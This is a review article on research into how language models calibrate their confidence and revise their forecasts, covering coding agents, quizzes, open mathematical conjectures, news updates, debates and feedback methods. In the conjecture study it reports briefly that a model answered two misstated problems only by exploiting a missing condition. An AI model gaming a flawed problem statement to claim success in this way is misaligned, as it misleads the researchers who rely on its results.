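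After submitting their work, the models gave a final estimate. Four of the ten then discriminated significantly better than after the first step: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. Several Sonnet models also recovered some discrimination. Models that could reason did no better overall than those that couldn't, so the lack of reasoning in the contract experiment probably doesn't explain the overconfidence there.

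Nobody appears to have repeated the contract experiment with models released in 2026. The closest newer study, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested three models on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. For each task, a second agent running the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code change, or patch.

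| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast three-quarters through | Forecast after | Forecast after, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The standard error of each success rate is under 5 points, so chance can't explain gaps of this size. Here confidence fell during the work, whereas it had risen for the Sonnet models. It may have fallen because the tasks were harder, or because the agent making the estimate was reading someone else's unfinished work, with instructions to look for signs of confusion.

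The falling confidence was not a useful warning of failure. For GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini, it had no significant relationship with the outcome. For Claude, the relationship was weak and in the wrong direction, because its estimates fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points).

Seeing the finished patch didn't improve the predictions either. For all three models, the AUROC was lower after the work than before it (0.58 against 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 against 0.64 for Claude and 0.51 against 0.53 for Gemini). None of these differences is significant alone, but more information should have produced a clear improvement. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch is falsely reassuring. In one task, the agent first gave a 45% chance of success because the fix needed an exact setting name that would be hard to find. It raised this to 82% after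 seeing a sensible-looking patch, which failed.

Telling the agent to look for bugs made it less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so the agent became more cautious but no better at spotting failures. Platt scaling reduced its ECE much further, from 0.42 to 0.01, probably by moving almost every forecast close to 35%. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, which suggests that the search found real faults. With 100 tasks, though, this difference could be due to chance.

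A model may recognise hard tasks more easily than failing attempts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports this pattern for a small agent trained on the outcomes of its own attempts.

### People and chatbots before and after a quiz

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people in five studies between late 2023 and March 2025. In three of them, participants estimated how many answers they would get right, did the task, and then estimated how many they had got right. The first task was to identify 20 quick hand-drawn sketches. The second and third were two-choice quizzes, with 22 questions on general knowledge and 30 about an unnamed university.

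| Task | Participant | Expected before | Actually right | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| General knowledge (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
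| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Gemini did worst on the sketches and then raised its estimate by more than four. It also raised its estimate after both quizzes. ChatGPT's estimate rose by nearly three after the sketches but hardly changed after the quizzes. Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's article about the study, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. But Claude Haiku lowered its estimate after both quizzes and was then closer to its real score each time.

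People also lowered their estimates every time, whether or not they should have. Before the general-knowledge quiz, their estimates were almost exactly right. Afterwards, they thought they had got 9.7 questions right, fewer than the 11 they could expect from guessing. If people generally feel less confident after a difficult task, that would look like learning in the other two studies, where they started out overconfident. The sketch task provides better evidence of learning, because individual people's estimates moved closer to their own scores, with the average error falling from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. The same explanations could apply to Haiku, which was overconfident before both quizzes.

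Cash and colleagues conclude that the chatbots mostly lack the capacity to learn from experience. The study doesn't test this well, because nobody told the participants which of their answers in the main rounds were right. They saw the correct answers only for a few practice questions, before making their first estimate. A chatbot that overestimated its score after the quiz misjudged its answers without having seen the results.

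The practice round suggests that Gemini made little use of results. It identified fewer than 5% of the sketches in the main round, so in most runs it probably got all five practice sketches wrong and saw the right answers. It still predicted that it would get half of the next 20 right. That might be defensible if it had started with an estimate of 75% and given it the weight of 10 past cases, since five failures would then lower it to exactly 50%. But Gemini had no good reason to later raise its prediction to 14.4 of the 20, because its only new information was its own guesses.

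In the other two studies, participants predicted events that hadn't happened yet. Over ten weeks of American football games, people picked 60.6% of winners correctly and expected 58.7%, while ChatGPT got 66.4% and expected 67.1%. Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) got 56.7% and expected 65.7%. For the 2024 Oscars, people got 3.7 of nine categories right and expected 4.3, while ChatGPT got 5.2 and expected 5.8. Gemini got 6.1 and expected 6.1, but this is weak evidence of good calibration because all 15 of its runs covered the same nine categories.

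Chatbots seemed better calibrated about other people's contests than about their own performance. This may be because much has been published about how predictable the results of football games and famous awards are, but nothing about how well a particular version of Gemini recognises sketches.

### Do models trust their own answers too much?

Results from the sketch task and the software tasks suggest that a model can become more confident just by producing a plausible-looking answer. This may be because models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears to be their own.

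In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They placed the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, on all three measures of confidence.

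| Measure of confidence | Average increase when the answer appears as the model's own |
|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" when asked whether the answer is correct | 16 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points |
| Verbal label, from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points |

The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35 points for the larger Qwen model.

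The researchers propose a simple remedy of presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence. This lowered calibration error in most cases. However, the test covered all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The answers a model chooses are right much more often, and the remedy could make the model underconfident about those. The models tested are also fairly small, and the effect may differ in the leading commercial ones.

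Kaddour and colleagues compared how confident models were in their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT also solved more of the 100 tasks in the full study (35% against 22%), so the ratings may reflect a real difference in quality rather than a bias by GPT towards its own work.

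Studies in which models judge written answers are similarly divided. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference among models for their own output. In one earlier study it reviews, 20 models compared their own answers with another model's answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's. Another study in the review found that strong models' apparent bias towards their own answers on checkable questions was mostly justified, because those answers were right. But the review also reports that just labelling an answer as the model's own can change its score.

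These findings can be consistent, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed only who appeared to have written the answer, while most of the other tests asked models to judge unlabelled text. The label could sway a model that cannot recognise its own writing and does not prefer it. The label's effect matters more in ordinary use, where a model asked to check its work usually sees it as its own earlier reply.

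### A model chooses which conjectures to attack

A newer model also greatly overestimated its chances of settling open problems in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved spaces. They asked only for problems that the model estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be lesser known and half moderately well known.

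The model made its forecasts on 12 August 2026 and worked on the problems until 1 September. It could search the literature, run computations, and use parallel copies of itself to do research and review the results. The researchers then removed 13 problems from the analysis. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, two of them by the model while it prepared the list. The other five were misstated, and the model had answered two of those only by exploiting a missing condition.

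The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems, or 10.3%, with proofs checked in the proof-checking language Lean. Its average forecast was a 61.7% chance of success, which implies about 54 solutions.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
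| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time and 0.093 for a forecaster who knew the overall success rate, 10.3%, and gave it for every problem. The model had often found a promising way to reduce a problem to a simpler one and mistaken this for most of a proof. Its most confident forecast, at 90%, failed because the simpler problem was also unsolved.

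The forecasts did seem useful for deciding which problems to try first. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70.

The evidence for this ranking ability is fairly weak because there were only nine successes. The standard error of the AUROC is about 0.10, so the true value could be little better than chance. One argument also settled two linked problems and another settled three, so counting each group as a single success leaves only about six.

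The model's selection of problems makes its overconfidence look worse than it would on a random set. The list had to contain 100 problems with forecasts of at least 50%, so the model had to leave out any problem it rated lower. Nearly half of the forecasts were in the lowest permitted range. Any forecaster that picks the most promising cases from a large pool will also tend to pick those it has overrated. Even if the model's estimates were right on average over all open problems in the field, they would be too high for those on its list.

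This can't excuse the whole gap, since the model could have offered a shorter list. The difficulty of the problems probably also contributed. Michael and colleagues found the hard-easy effect across eleven models. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, but the real chance was under 10%. On easier science and reading questions, most of the same models were underconfident. A model that has mostly seen problems it can solve may not lower its forecasts far enough for research mathematics.

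The model made all its conjecture forecasts before the main attempts, and the researchers don't report asking it to revise them as failures accumulated. Asking for revisions would have been a good test of whether the model learns from results. If its average forecast of 62% carried the weight of 50 past cases, four successes in 40 attempts should lower it to about 39%, a much larger change than eight coding contracts could justify.

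## Revising a forecast when news or argument arrives

Several models learned little from their own failures in the contract experiment, but there is only partial evidence that such models are bad at revising probabilities in general. Recent models usually move their forecasts in the right direction when they get useful evidence, and they respond well to clear evidence, such as a goal in a match. But they often change their forecasts by the wrong amount, and in debates both sides tend to become more confident that they are right.

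### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) derives it for yes/no events as

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the event happens})}{P(\text{evidence if it does not})}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 20% chance of becoming law, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a committee then approves it. If committees approve 80% of the bills that become law and 20% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Multiplying the old odds by 4 gives new odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. The same vote would raise a forecast of 90% only to 97%, so a small change in percentage points is not always an underreaction.

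A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Five articles about the same committee vote are one piece of evidence. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by 4 for each article would go from 20% to over 99%.

### Small models against the Metaculus crowd

The September 2025 study *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* compared how six small open models and human forecasters revised their forecasts. It used 1,613 pairs, each consisting of a yes/no Metaculus question and a news item. Each question had at least 100 human forecasts. The researchers treated a new comment on a question as a sign of news, then searched the previous week's articles for the one most similar to the comment.

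Each model rated the event's likelihood from 1 to 10 as of the day the question opened, and again as of the article's date, with the headline in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in the model's rating with the change in the crowd's forecast. This is fairer than comparing it with the outcome, because a sensible revision can move a forecast away from what eventually happens.

The models matched the direction of the crowd's revision (up, down or no change) in only 22% to 35% of cases. Random guessing would give 33%. Their revisions typically differed in size from the crowd's by about 15 percentage points, and on average the models ended up further from the crowd than they had started. The study concludes that they reacted far too little to news.

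The way the study measured revisions makes this conclusion less certain. A rating from 1 to 10 can only move in steps of 10 percentage points, so if the crowd moves by 3 points, a model must either keep its rating or move too far. The study also transformed the probability the crowd gave to the correct answer, using a formula that turns 100% into 73%. The models instead rated the chance of "yes". The paper describes no conversion for questions that resolved "no", and without one, a model that moved with the crowd on those questions would count as moving against it.

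The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The best one, with 8 billion parameters, then agreed with the crowd 49% of the time, compared with 34% when it gave ratings. The larger models often answered that the forecast shouldn't change, which is better evidence of underreaction than the ratings are.

Giving the models every news item since the question opened did not help more than giving them only the latest one. Agreement with the crowd on direction fell from 35% to 32% for one larger model and from 34% to 30% for another, and it hardly changed for the smallest. The full history should have been more useful, since the crowd's revision also covered the whole period. With more items, the larger models more often predicted a trend where the crowd had not moved. Adding the crowd's current forecast to the prompt made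 no measurable difference.

### Newer models improve with research

All six of those models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models that can do their own research improve their forecasts as events unfold. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) asked 12 models for forecasts at an early, middle and late stage of each event. The table shows average Brier scores, which are presumably summed over several outcomes and so not comparable with scores for yes/no questions.

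| Forecaster | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Models without research tools | about 0.77 | about 0.77 |
| Models with research tools | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Models with research tools and memory | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Market | 0.597 | 0.438 |

The market improved two and a half times as much as the models. The models may have given new evidence too little weight, failed to find it, or both. Those that recorded the most new evidence tended to improve most, with a rank correlation of 0.74, so failure to find evidence seems to be at least part of the problem. Memory of earlier work did not help, much as the full news history had not helped the small models.

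Forecasts can also improve during a single research session. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), a model trained for forecasting recorded its probability at intervals as it worked. Its Brier score on 229 ForecastBench questions fell from 0.200 at the first record to 0.160 at the last, but changed little over the final quarter of the work. Greater confidence did not always come with better forecasts.

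### Overreaction to scientific evidence

Current models can also react too strongly. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on biological hypotheses, such as whether a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results and lowered it after contrary ones.

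The revisions were too large. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in log-odds with how much more often the hypotheses turned out true after such changes. A slope of 1 means the revisions are the right size, and a lower slope means they are too large. An untrained open model had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning. If it raised a forecast from 50% to 91%, multiplying the odds by 10, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35, to 57%. The two commercial models did better but still overreacted. Only a model trained on outcomes came close to the right size, with a slope of 0.89.

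Some of this comes from run-to-run variation, which has no predictive value and so lowers the slope. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), rerunning a small model's forecasts with no new information moved them by 6 percentage points on average and flipped 12% of its answers. Noise of this size would also hide many small, correct revisions in the Metaculus study.

The two commercial models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of about 0.74 and 0.75, but their Brier scores were no better than if they had always forecast 50%. Their probabilities were generally too low.

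It is hard to say whether models generally underreact or overreact. The Metaculus study used headlines whose relevance was often unclear, while Igoe and colleagues supplied measurements with effect sizes and significance levels. Models may ignore evidence that looks marginal and give too much weight to evidence that looks precise. The studies also used different models and measures, so this explanation remains untested.

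### When reasoning reinforces the first guess

A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of its own next revision. If it expects its 70% forecast to rise to 75%, it should already forecast 75%. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this principle to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, without knowing any outcomes. A second model estimated the probability expressed at each step of the reasoning. The researchers then checked whether higher starting probabilities were followed by larger upward revisions.

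When a model reasoned on its own, its revisions were predictable from its starting probability in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The effect was weakest in forecasting, where the average slope of revision against starting probability was 0.037. At that rate, a forecast that starts at 80% is revised upwards by about 1.5 percentage points more at each step than one that starts at 40%. The slope was nearly three times as large for contested opinions from an online forum.

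Noise can't explain this result, because a first estimate that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which pushes the slope below zero. The fault could still lie in the first estimate rather than the reasoning, since a model that starts out too cautious should become more extreme as it reasons. However, the forecasting set-ups with stronger effects had worse Brier scores, which suggests that the reasoning often did harm. The study covers only revisions made during reasoning, without new outside evidence, and its models date from 2024 and early 2025.

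### Probabilities that don't match later answers or bets

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested whether models revise their probabilities as Bayes' rule requires, given the models' own estimates. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of a patient's measurements and used each model's token probabilities to get a probability of diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and got a second probability. They also asked the models how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used the answers to calculate what the second probability should have been.

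The typical gap between a model's second probability and the calculated one ranged from 24 percentage points, for a small Llama model, to 50, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap alone doesn't show which was wrong, because it is hard to say how likely a particular set of measurements is. But for every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than both the calculated one and the first, which used only half the information. This may be because the models' token probabilities became too extreme as the evidence grew.

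Making a model apply Bayes' rule explicitly does not always improve its forecasts. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps a written summary of its evidence and revises its probability after each search. This worked better than having a model estimate likelihood ratios for the same evidence and multiplying them. News reports overlap, and multiplying their ratios counts the information they share more than once.

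Pal and colleagues also tested whether models bet according to their forecasts. They asked each model for the probability of an event on Metaculus, then showed it a market probability and let it bet. A model that gives an event a 45% chance when the market probability is 60% should bet against it. No model followed its own forecast more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs in most cases.

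A model has good reason to revise its forecast after seeing the market's figure, but that doesn't explain these bets. A model might sensibly move from 45% to 58%, but it should still bet against the event because its forecast is below the market's 60%. When the forecast and the market are only a few points apart, noise could easily reverse the bet. Models might also bet on whatever they think will happen, regardless of price. A model that gives an event 70% when the market is at 80% would then bet on it, although the price is too high. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so the problem was not simply an inability to do the arithmetic.

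Good calibration did not guarantee consistency. The table shows the rank correlation across the models between calibration on a task and several kinds of consistency. A positive number means that better-calibrated models tended to be more consistent.

| Kind of consistency | Correlation with calibration |
|---|---|
| Revising by Bayes' rule | 0.96 |
| Betting in line with token probabilities, to maximise profit | −0.46 |
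| Betting in line with token probabilities, to maximise log wealth | −0.25 |
| Betting in line with stated probabilities, to maximise profit | 0.25 |
| Betting in line with stated probabilities, to maximise log wealth | 0.11 |
| Defending confident answers more often than doubtful ones | 0.16 |

With seven models, a correlation needs to be at least about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and only the first result reaches that threshold. The negative correlations therefore don't show that well-calibrated models bet worse.

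A model can be well calibrated and still place bets that don't match its forecasts, because calibration depends only on the stated chances and the outcomes. The model doesn't have to use the number from one answer when it writes the next. In the contract experiment, where decisions did fit the stated chances, both were given in the same reply.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found a closer link between beliefs and actions. A model repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with an opponent that followed a fixed strategy. The belief about that strategy expressed in the model's reasoning mostly shaped its choices. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model at first cooperated too much to get the best score, but it had identified the strategy by rounds 11 to 20. It did worse against an opponent that copied its last move, ending with the wrong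 belief almost half the time. Both opponents are much easier to learn about than a prediction market because they respond every round and never change their rule.

### Why a goal is easier to use than a record of errors

Models revise their forecasts well during football matches. Besides collecting pre-match forecasts for *WorldCupArena*, Wang and colleagues asked three models for new forecasts about every seven minutes during some of the matches. Each time, they gave the models the minute, the score, the main events and the available statistics. The table compares the forecasts just before and just after the score changed.

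| Model | Score changes | Right result before | Right result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 208 | 66.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 227 | 55.4% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 229 | 64.6% | 78.5% |

The models' Brier scores improved too, so their probabilities got better as well as their picks. But picking whichever team is ahead would also become more accurate after most goals, and the study doesn't compare the models with this rule or with live betting odds. GPT-5.4 was about 10 points behind the others before the score changed and almost level with them afterwards, which suggests that the models' accuracy after a goal came mostly from knowing the match score. As Wang and colleagues point out, the models adapted to goals but did not anticipate them.

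A goal is very strong evidence about who will win. Suppose two equal teams are level after an hour, and goals come at the World Cup's average rate. A simple goal model gives each team a 26% chance of winning. If one of them scores, its chance rises to about 74%, so the goal multiplies its odds by nearly 8. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) notes that a match has only about three goals, so a good forecaster must also learn from what happens between them. The comparison before and after goals doesn't test this harder skill.

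A missed forecast is much weaker evidence of bias. Suppose a model gives favourites a 70% chance of winning, but the true figure may be 60%. A favourite fails to win 40% of the time if the model is overconfident and 30% of the time if it is calibrated, so one miss multiplies the odds of overconfidence by only 1.33. Each win lowers those odds. If the true figure is 60%, an average of about 90 forecasts would be needed to provide as much evidence as that one goal.

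A goal is also easier for a model to interpret than a list of its own past forecasts. The current score includes all the earlier goals, so the model can ignore their order, and its training data contains many reports of teams that led after an hour. A list of past forecasts has no such running total, and hardly any text shows how often a particular model's 70% forecasts come true. A model can therefore be good at updating its forecasts during a match and still learn almost nothing from its errors over a season.

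### Both sides of a debate grow more confident

An opponent's argument should also change a forecast. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had language models argue against each other in 60 three-round policy debates, and asked each side for its chance of winning as the debate went on. The average rose from 72.9% at the start to 83.3% by the last round. In more than 60% of debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance.

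Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their chances should add up to 100%, but by the end they added up to 167% on average. If good arguments justified one side's growing confidence, the other side's should have fallen by the same amount. The study used AI judges, whose verdicts may be unreliable, but the overconfidence doesn't depend on who won.

When the researchers told models that they were debating a copy of themselves and had exactly a 50% chance of winning, their average estimate still rose to about 57%. Human debaters are overconfident too, with an average estimate of about 65% in the figure Prasad and Nguyen cite. Prompting models to consider how they might lose reduced the rise.

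Arguing for an assigned side may encourage a model to sound confident. The model also has to judge its own speeches, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own, whether or not it is correct. The debate study used models from early 2025 or earlier, so its figures may not hold for current models.

Newer studies find a similar rise when models discuss questions that have a right answer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by 5.5 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong one. Groups that were wrong finished with nearly 90% confidence. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank by about 5 points, so confidence became less useful for telling them apart.

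*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found the same problem in small models. In the worst case, a model debating hard arithmetic questions averaged 98% confidence but was right 14% of the time. On another test, a model that reviewed its answers alone was 4.2 points more confident when right than when wrong. After debate, the difference was 1.4 points.

Debate can still improve the answers. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models discussed questions about cause and effect, and the discussion corrected 577 wrong answers that the first model had given with over 90% confidence. Both models became much more confident once they agreed. Some increase is reasonable because a second opinion is evidence, but it is weak evidence if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, as the four World Cup assistants did.

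## Score reports, written lessons and training on outcomes

Using past errors to improve forecasts works most reliably when the model does not have to devise the correction itself. Programs that learn a correction from thousands of resolved questions improve forecasts of new events, and so does retraining the model on outcomes, at least when the new questions resemble the old ones. Score reports make models somewhat less overconfident on quizzes, but lessons that models write for themselves have not measurably improved their forecasts of real events.

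### A score report in the prompt

In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models had to work out for themselves how overconfident they had been. In *Credence Calibration Game?*, the first version of the *REHEARSE* study, Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025) calculated this for the model and put the result in its prompt. They borrowed a game that Alexei Andreev, Zachary Alethia and a third developer created in 2012 to train people (*The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*). A player answers a two-choice question, states a confidence from 50% to 99%, and wins or loses points.

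Fang and colleagues tried two scoring rules. The last two rows of the table show the average points for a player who is right 70% of the time.

| Stated confidence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if right | 0 | 26 | 49 | 68 | 85 | 99 |
| Points if wrong, symmetric rule | 0 | −26 | −49 | −68 | −85 | −99 |
| Points if wrong, exponential rule | 0 | −32 | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |
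| Average at 70% right, symmetric | 0 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 34 | 40 |
| Average at 70% right, exponential | 0 | 9 | 12 | 8 | −10 | −100 |

The exponential rule is log loss on a different scale. A stated confidence of $c$ earns $100\log_2(2c)$ points if the answer is right and $100\log_2(2(1-c))$ if it is wrong, so stating one's true confidence gives the highest expected score. Under the symmetric rule, anyone who is right more than half the time should always claim 99%. Only the exponential rule is proper, although Fang and colleagues describe the game's scoring as proper.

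After each answer, the researchers told the model whether it was right and gave it its points, its accuracy and average confidence so far, and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." They then put this history in the prompt and asked new questions from MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions with up to ten options, and TriviaQA, which has open trivia questions. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of four open models.

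| Model | Test | ECE without the game | After symmetric game | After exponential game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 0.617 | 0.564 | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU-Pro | 0.599 | 0.538 | 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.640 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU-Pro | 0.517 | 0.388 | 0.410 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | TriviaQA | 0.176 | 0.097 | 0.089 |
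| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.453 | 0.387 | 0.345 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | TriviaQA | 0.205 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The ECE fell in every case, by an average of 7 points with the symmetric rule and 9 with the exponential one. For comparison, Fang and colleagues asked models to check their own answers, which lowered the ECE by about 2 points at most. Discrimination rose in six of the eight cases under both rules, but fell by about 6 points for the smaller Qwen model on TriviaQA.

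Feedback on the models' overconfidence, or just seeing a calibration exercise, seems a more likely cause of their improvement than the points. The models were probably not trying to maximise their score. If they had been, they would have learned from the symmetric game to claim 99% every time, but that game worked nearly as well as the exponential one.

The models also paid little attention to how much evidence there was. Fang and colleagues give an example of a five-question game in which Llama 8B was right four times, with an average confidence of 86%. Its feedback was "underconfident" after two questions and "overconfident" at the end. A perfectly calibrated player with the same confidences would get all five right 47% of the time and finish as "underconfident". The rest of the time it would finish as "overconfident", so the final label is almost a coin toss. Yet on MMLU-Pro, the smaller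 Qwen model's ECE fell by 11 points after five questions and by 10 after 50.

The remaining errors were large, especially on MMLU-Pro. The exponential game lowered average confidence by an estimated 7 to 15 points, but the models had been overconfident by 18 to 64 points. These estimates assume that nearly all of a model's error is overconfidence, so that its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE) is roughly its average confidence. Llama 8B's Brier score on MMLU-Pro improved from 0.592 to 0.492, still far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

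The models were unlikely to correct their confidence by the right amount, because their record came from two-choice questions. If a model is 6 points overconfident on those, its record doesn't show that it is 60 points overconfident on questions with ten options. A score report needs to cover questions like the ones the model will answer next.

The later version, *REHEARSE*, reports a larger improvement, with average ECE over four models and three tests falling from 0.311 to 0.130. But it combines the score report with step-by-step reasoning, which raised accuracy from 63.5% to 77.4%. By the same rough estimate, average confidence fell only from about 95% to 90%, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from getting more answers right.

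Neither version asked about future events or included the altered-record test.

### Lessons a model writes for itself

A model can also read its results and write its own instructions for next time. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve* (Kacholia, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, tested this on real events. Nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, forecast 136 yes/no Metaculus questions written after the models' training data ended.

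The models worked through 87 of these questions in batches of five or ten. After each batch, a model received its forecasts and reasons, the news summaries it had used, the outcomes, an account of what had happened, and its Brier score. The model wrote an analysis of its mistakes, then rewrote the prompt it would use for later forecasts. Kacholia kept the other 49 questions for testing the prompts.

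The rewritten prompts did not improve the models' forecasts. Averaged over all the prompts, Brier scores on the test questions ranged from 0.234 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.330 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%.

This was a fair test in one important respect, because Kacholia started with the best prompt from an earlier forecasting study. Reviews had found that many successful self-correction studies started with a weak prompt, which left easy improvements to make.

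However, 49 questions are too few to detect a modest improvement. Even when lowering forecasts from 70% to 58% is the right correction, it takes about 270 questions to show a clear gain. The result is still good evidence against a large benefit, which would probably have shown up in at least some of the nine models.

The feedback was also poorly suited to correcting probabilities. A Brier score of 0.30 on five questions doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high, too low or unlucky. Larger batches would have helped, but those with more than ten questions often exceeded the models' context windows. A model that rewrites its method after every five results is likely to react to luck, much like the *KellyBench* agent that kept switching to whichever betting rule had the best recent record.

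People have done better with more specific feedback. Kacholia describes a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal in which people forecast college football games in four weekly sessions. Their forecasts did not improve when they learned only who had won, but their calibration improved when they saw how often events happened at each probability they had used, though their discrimination sometimes got worse. Kacholia's models got a great deal of information about each question but were not shown frequencies of this kind.

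### A memory that the model rewrites

Written notes can help when they describe the thing being predicted. Lu, Tamo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-RNN*, gave models a short memory to rewrite after every prediction. After a wrong prediction, the model received both its own answer and the right one, and had to correct any mistaken beliefs in the memory instead of just adding a note.

They tested ten models on predicting the main diagnosis at a patient's next hospital visit, the next day's weather, and the closing price of the S&P 500. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including a version in which another model criticised the predictions without access to the outcomes.

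| What the model had | Diagnosis right | Weather summary right | Share-price error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observations only | 28.0% | 70.6% | 1.499 |
| Full history | 35.0% | 72.0% | 1.440 |
| Summaries it never revised | 43.4% | 73.4% | 1.309 |
| Memory revised using true outcomes | 55.2% | 74.8% | 1.287 |
| Memory revised using criticism | 30.8% | 72.0% | 1.545 |

The outcomes clearly mattered, because rewriting the memory using criticism alone gave worse results on all three tasks than never revising it. For share prices, the criticism-only version did even worse than the model with no memory, although Lu and colleagues write that this version significantly outperformed that model.

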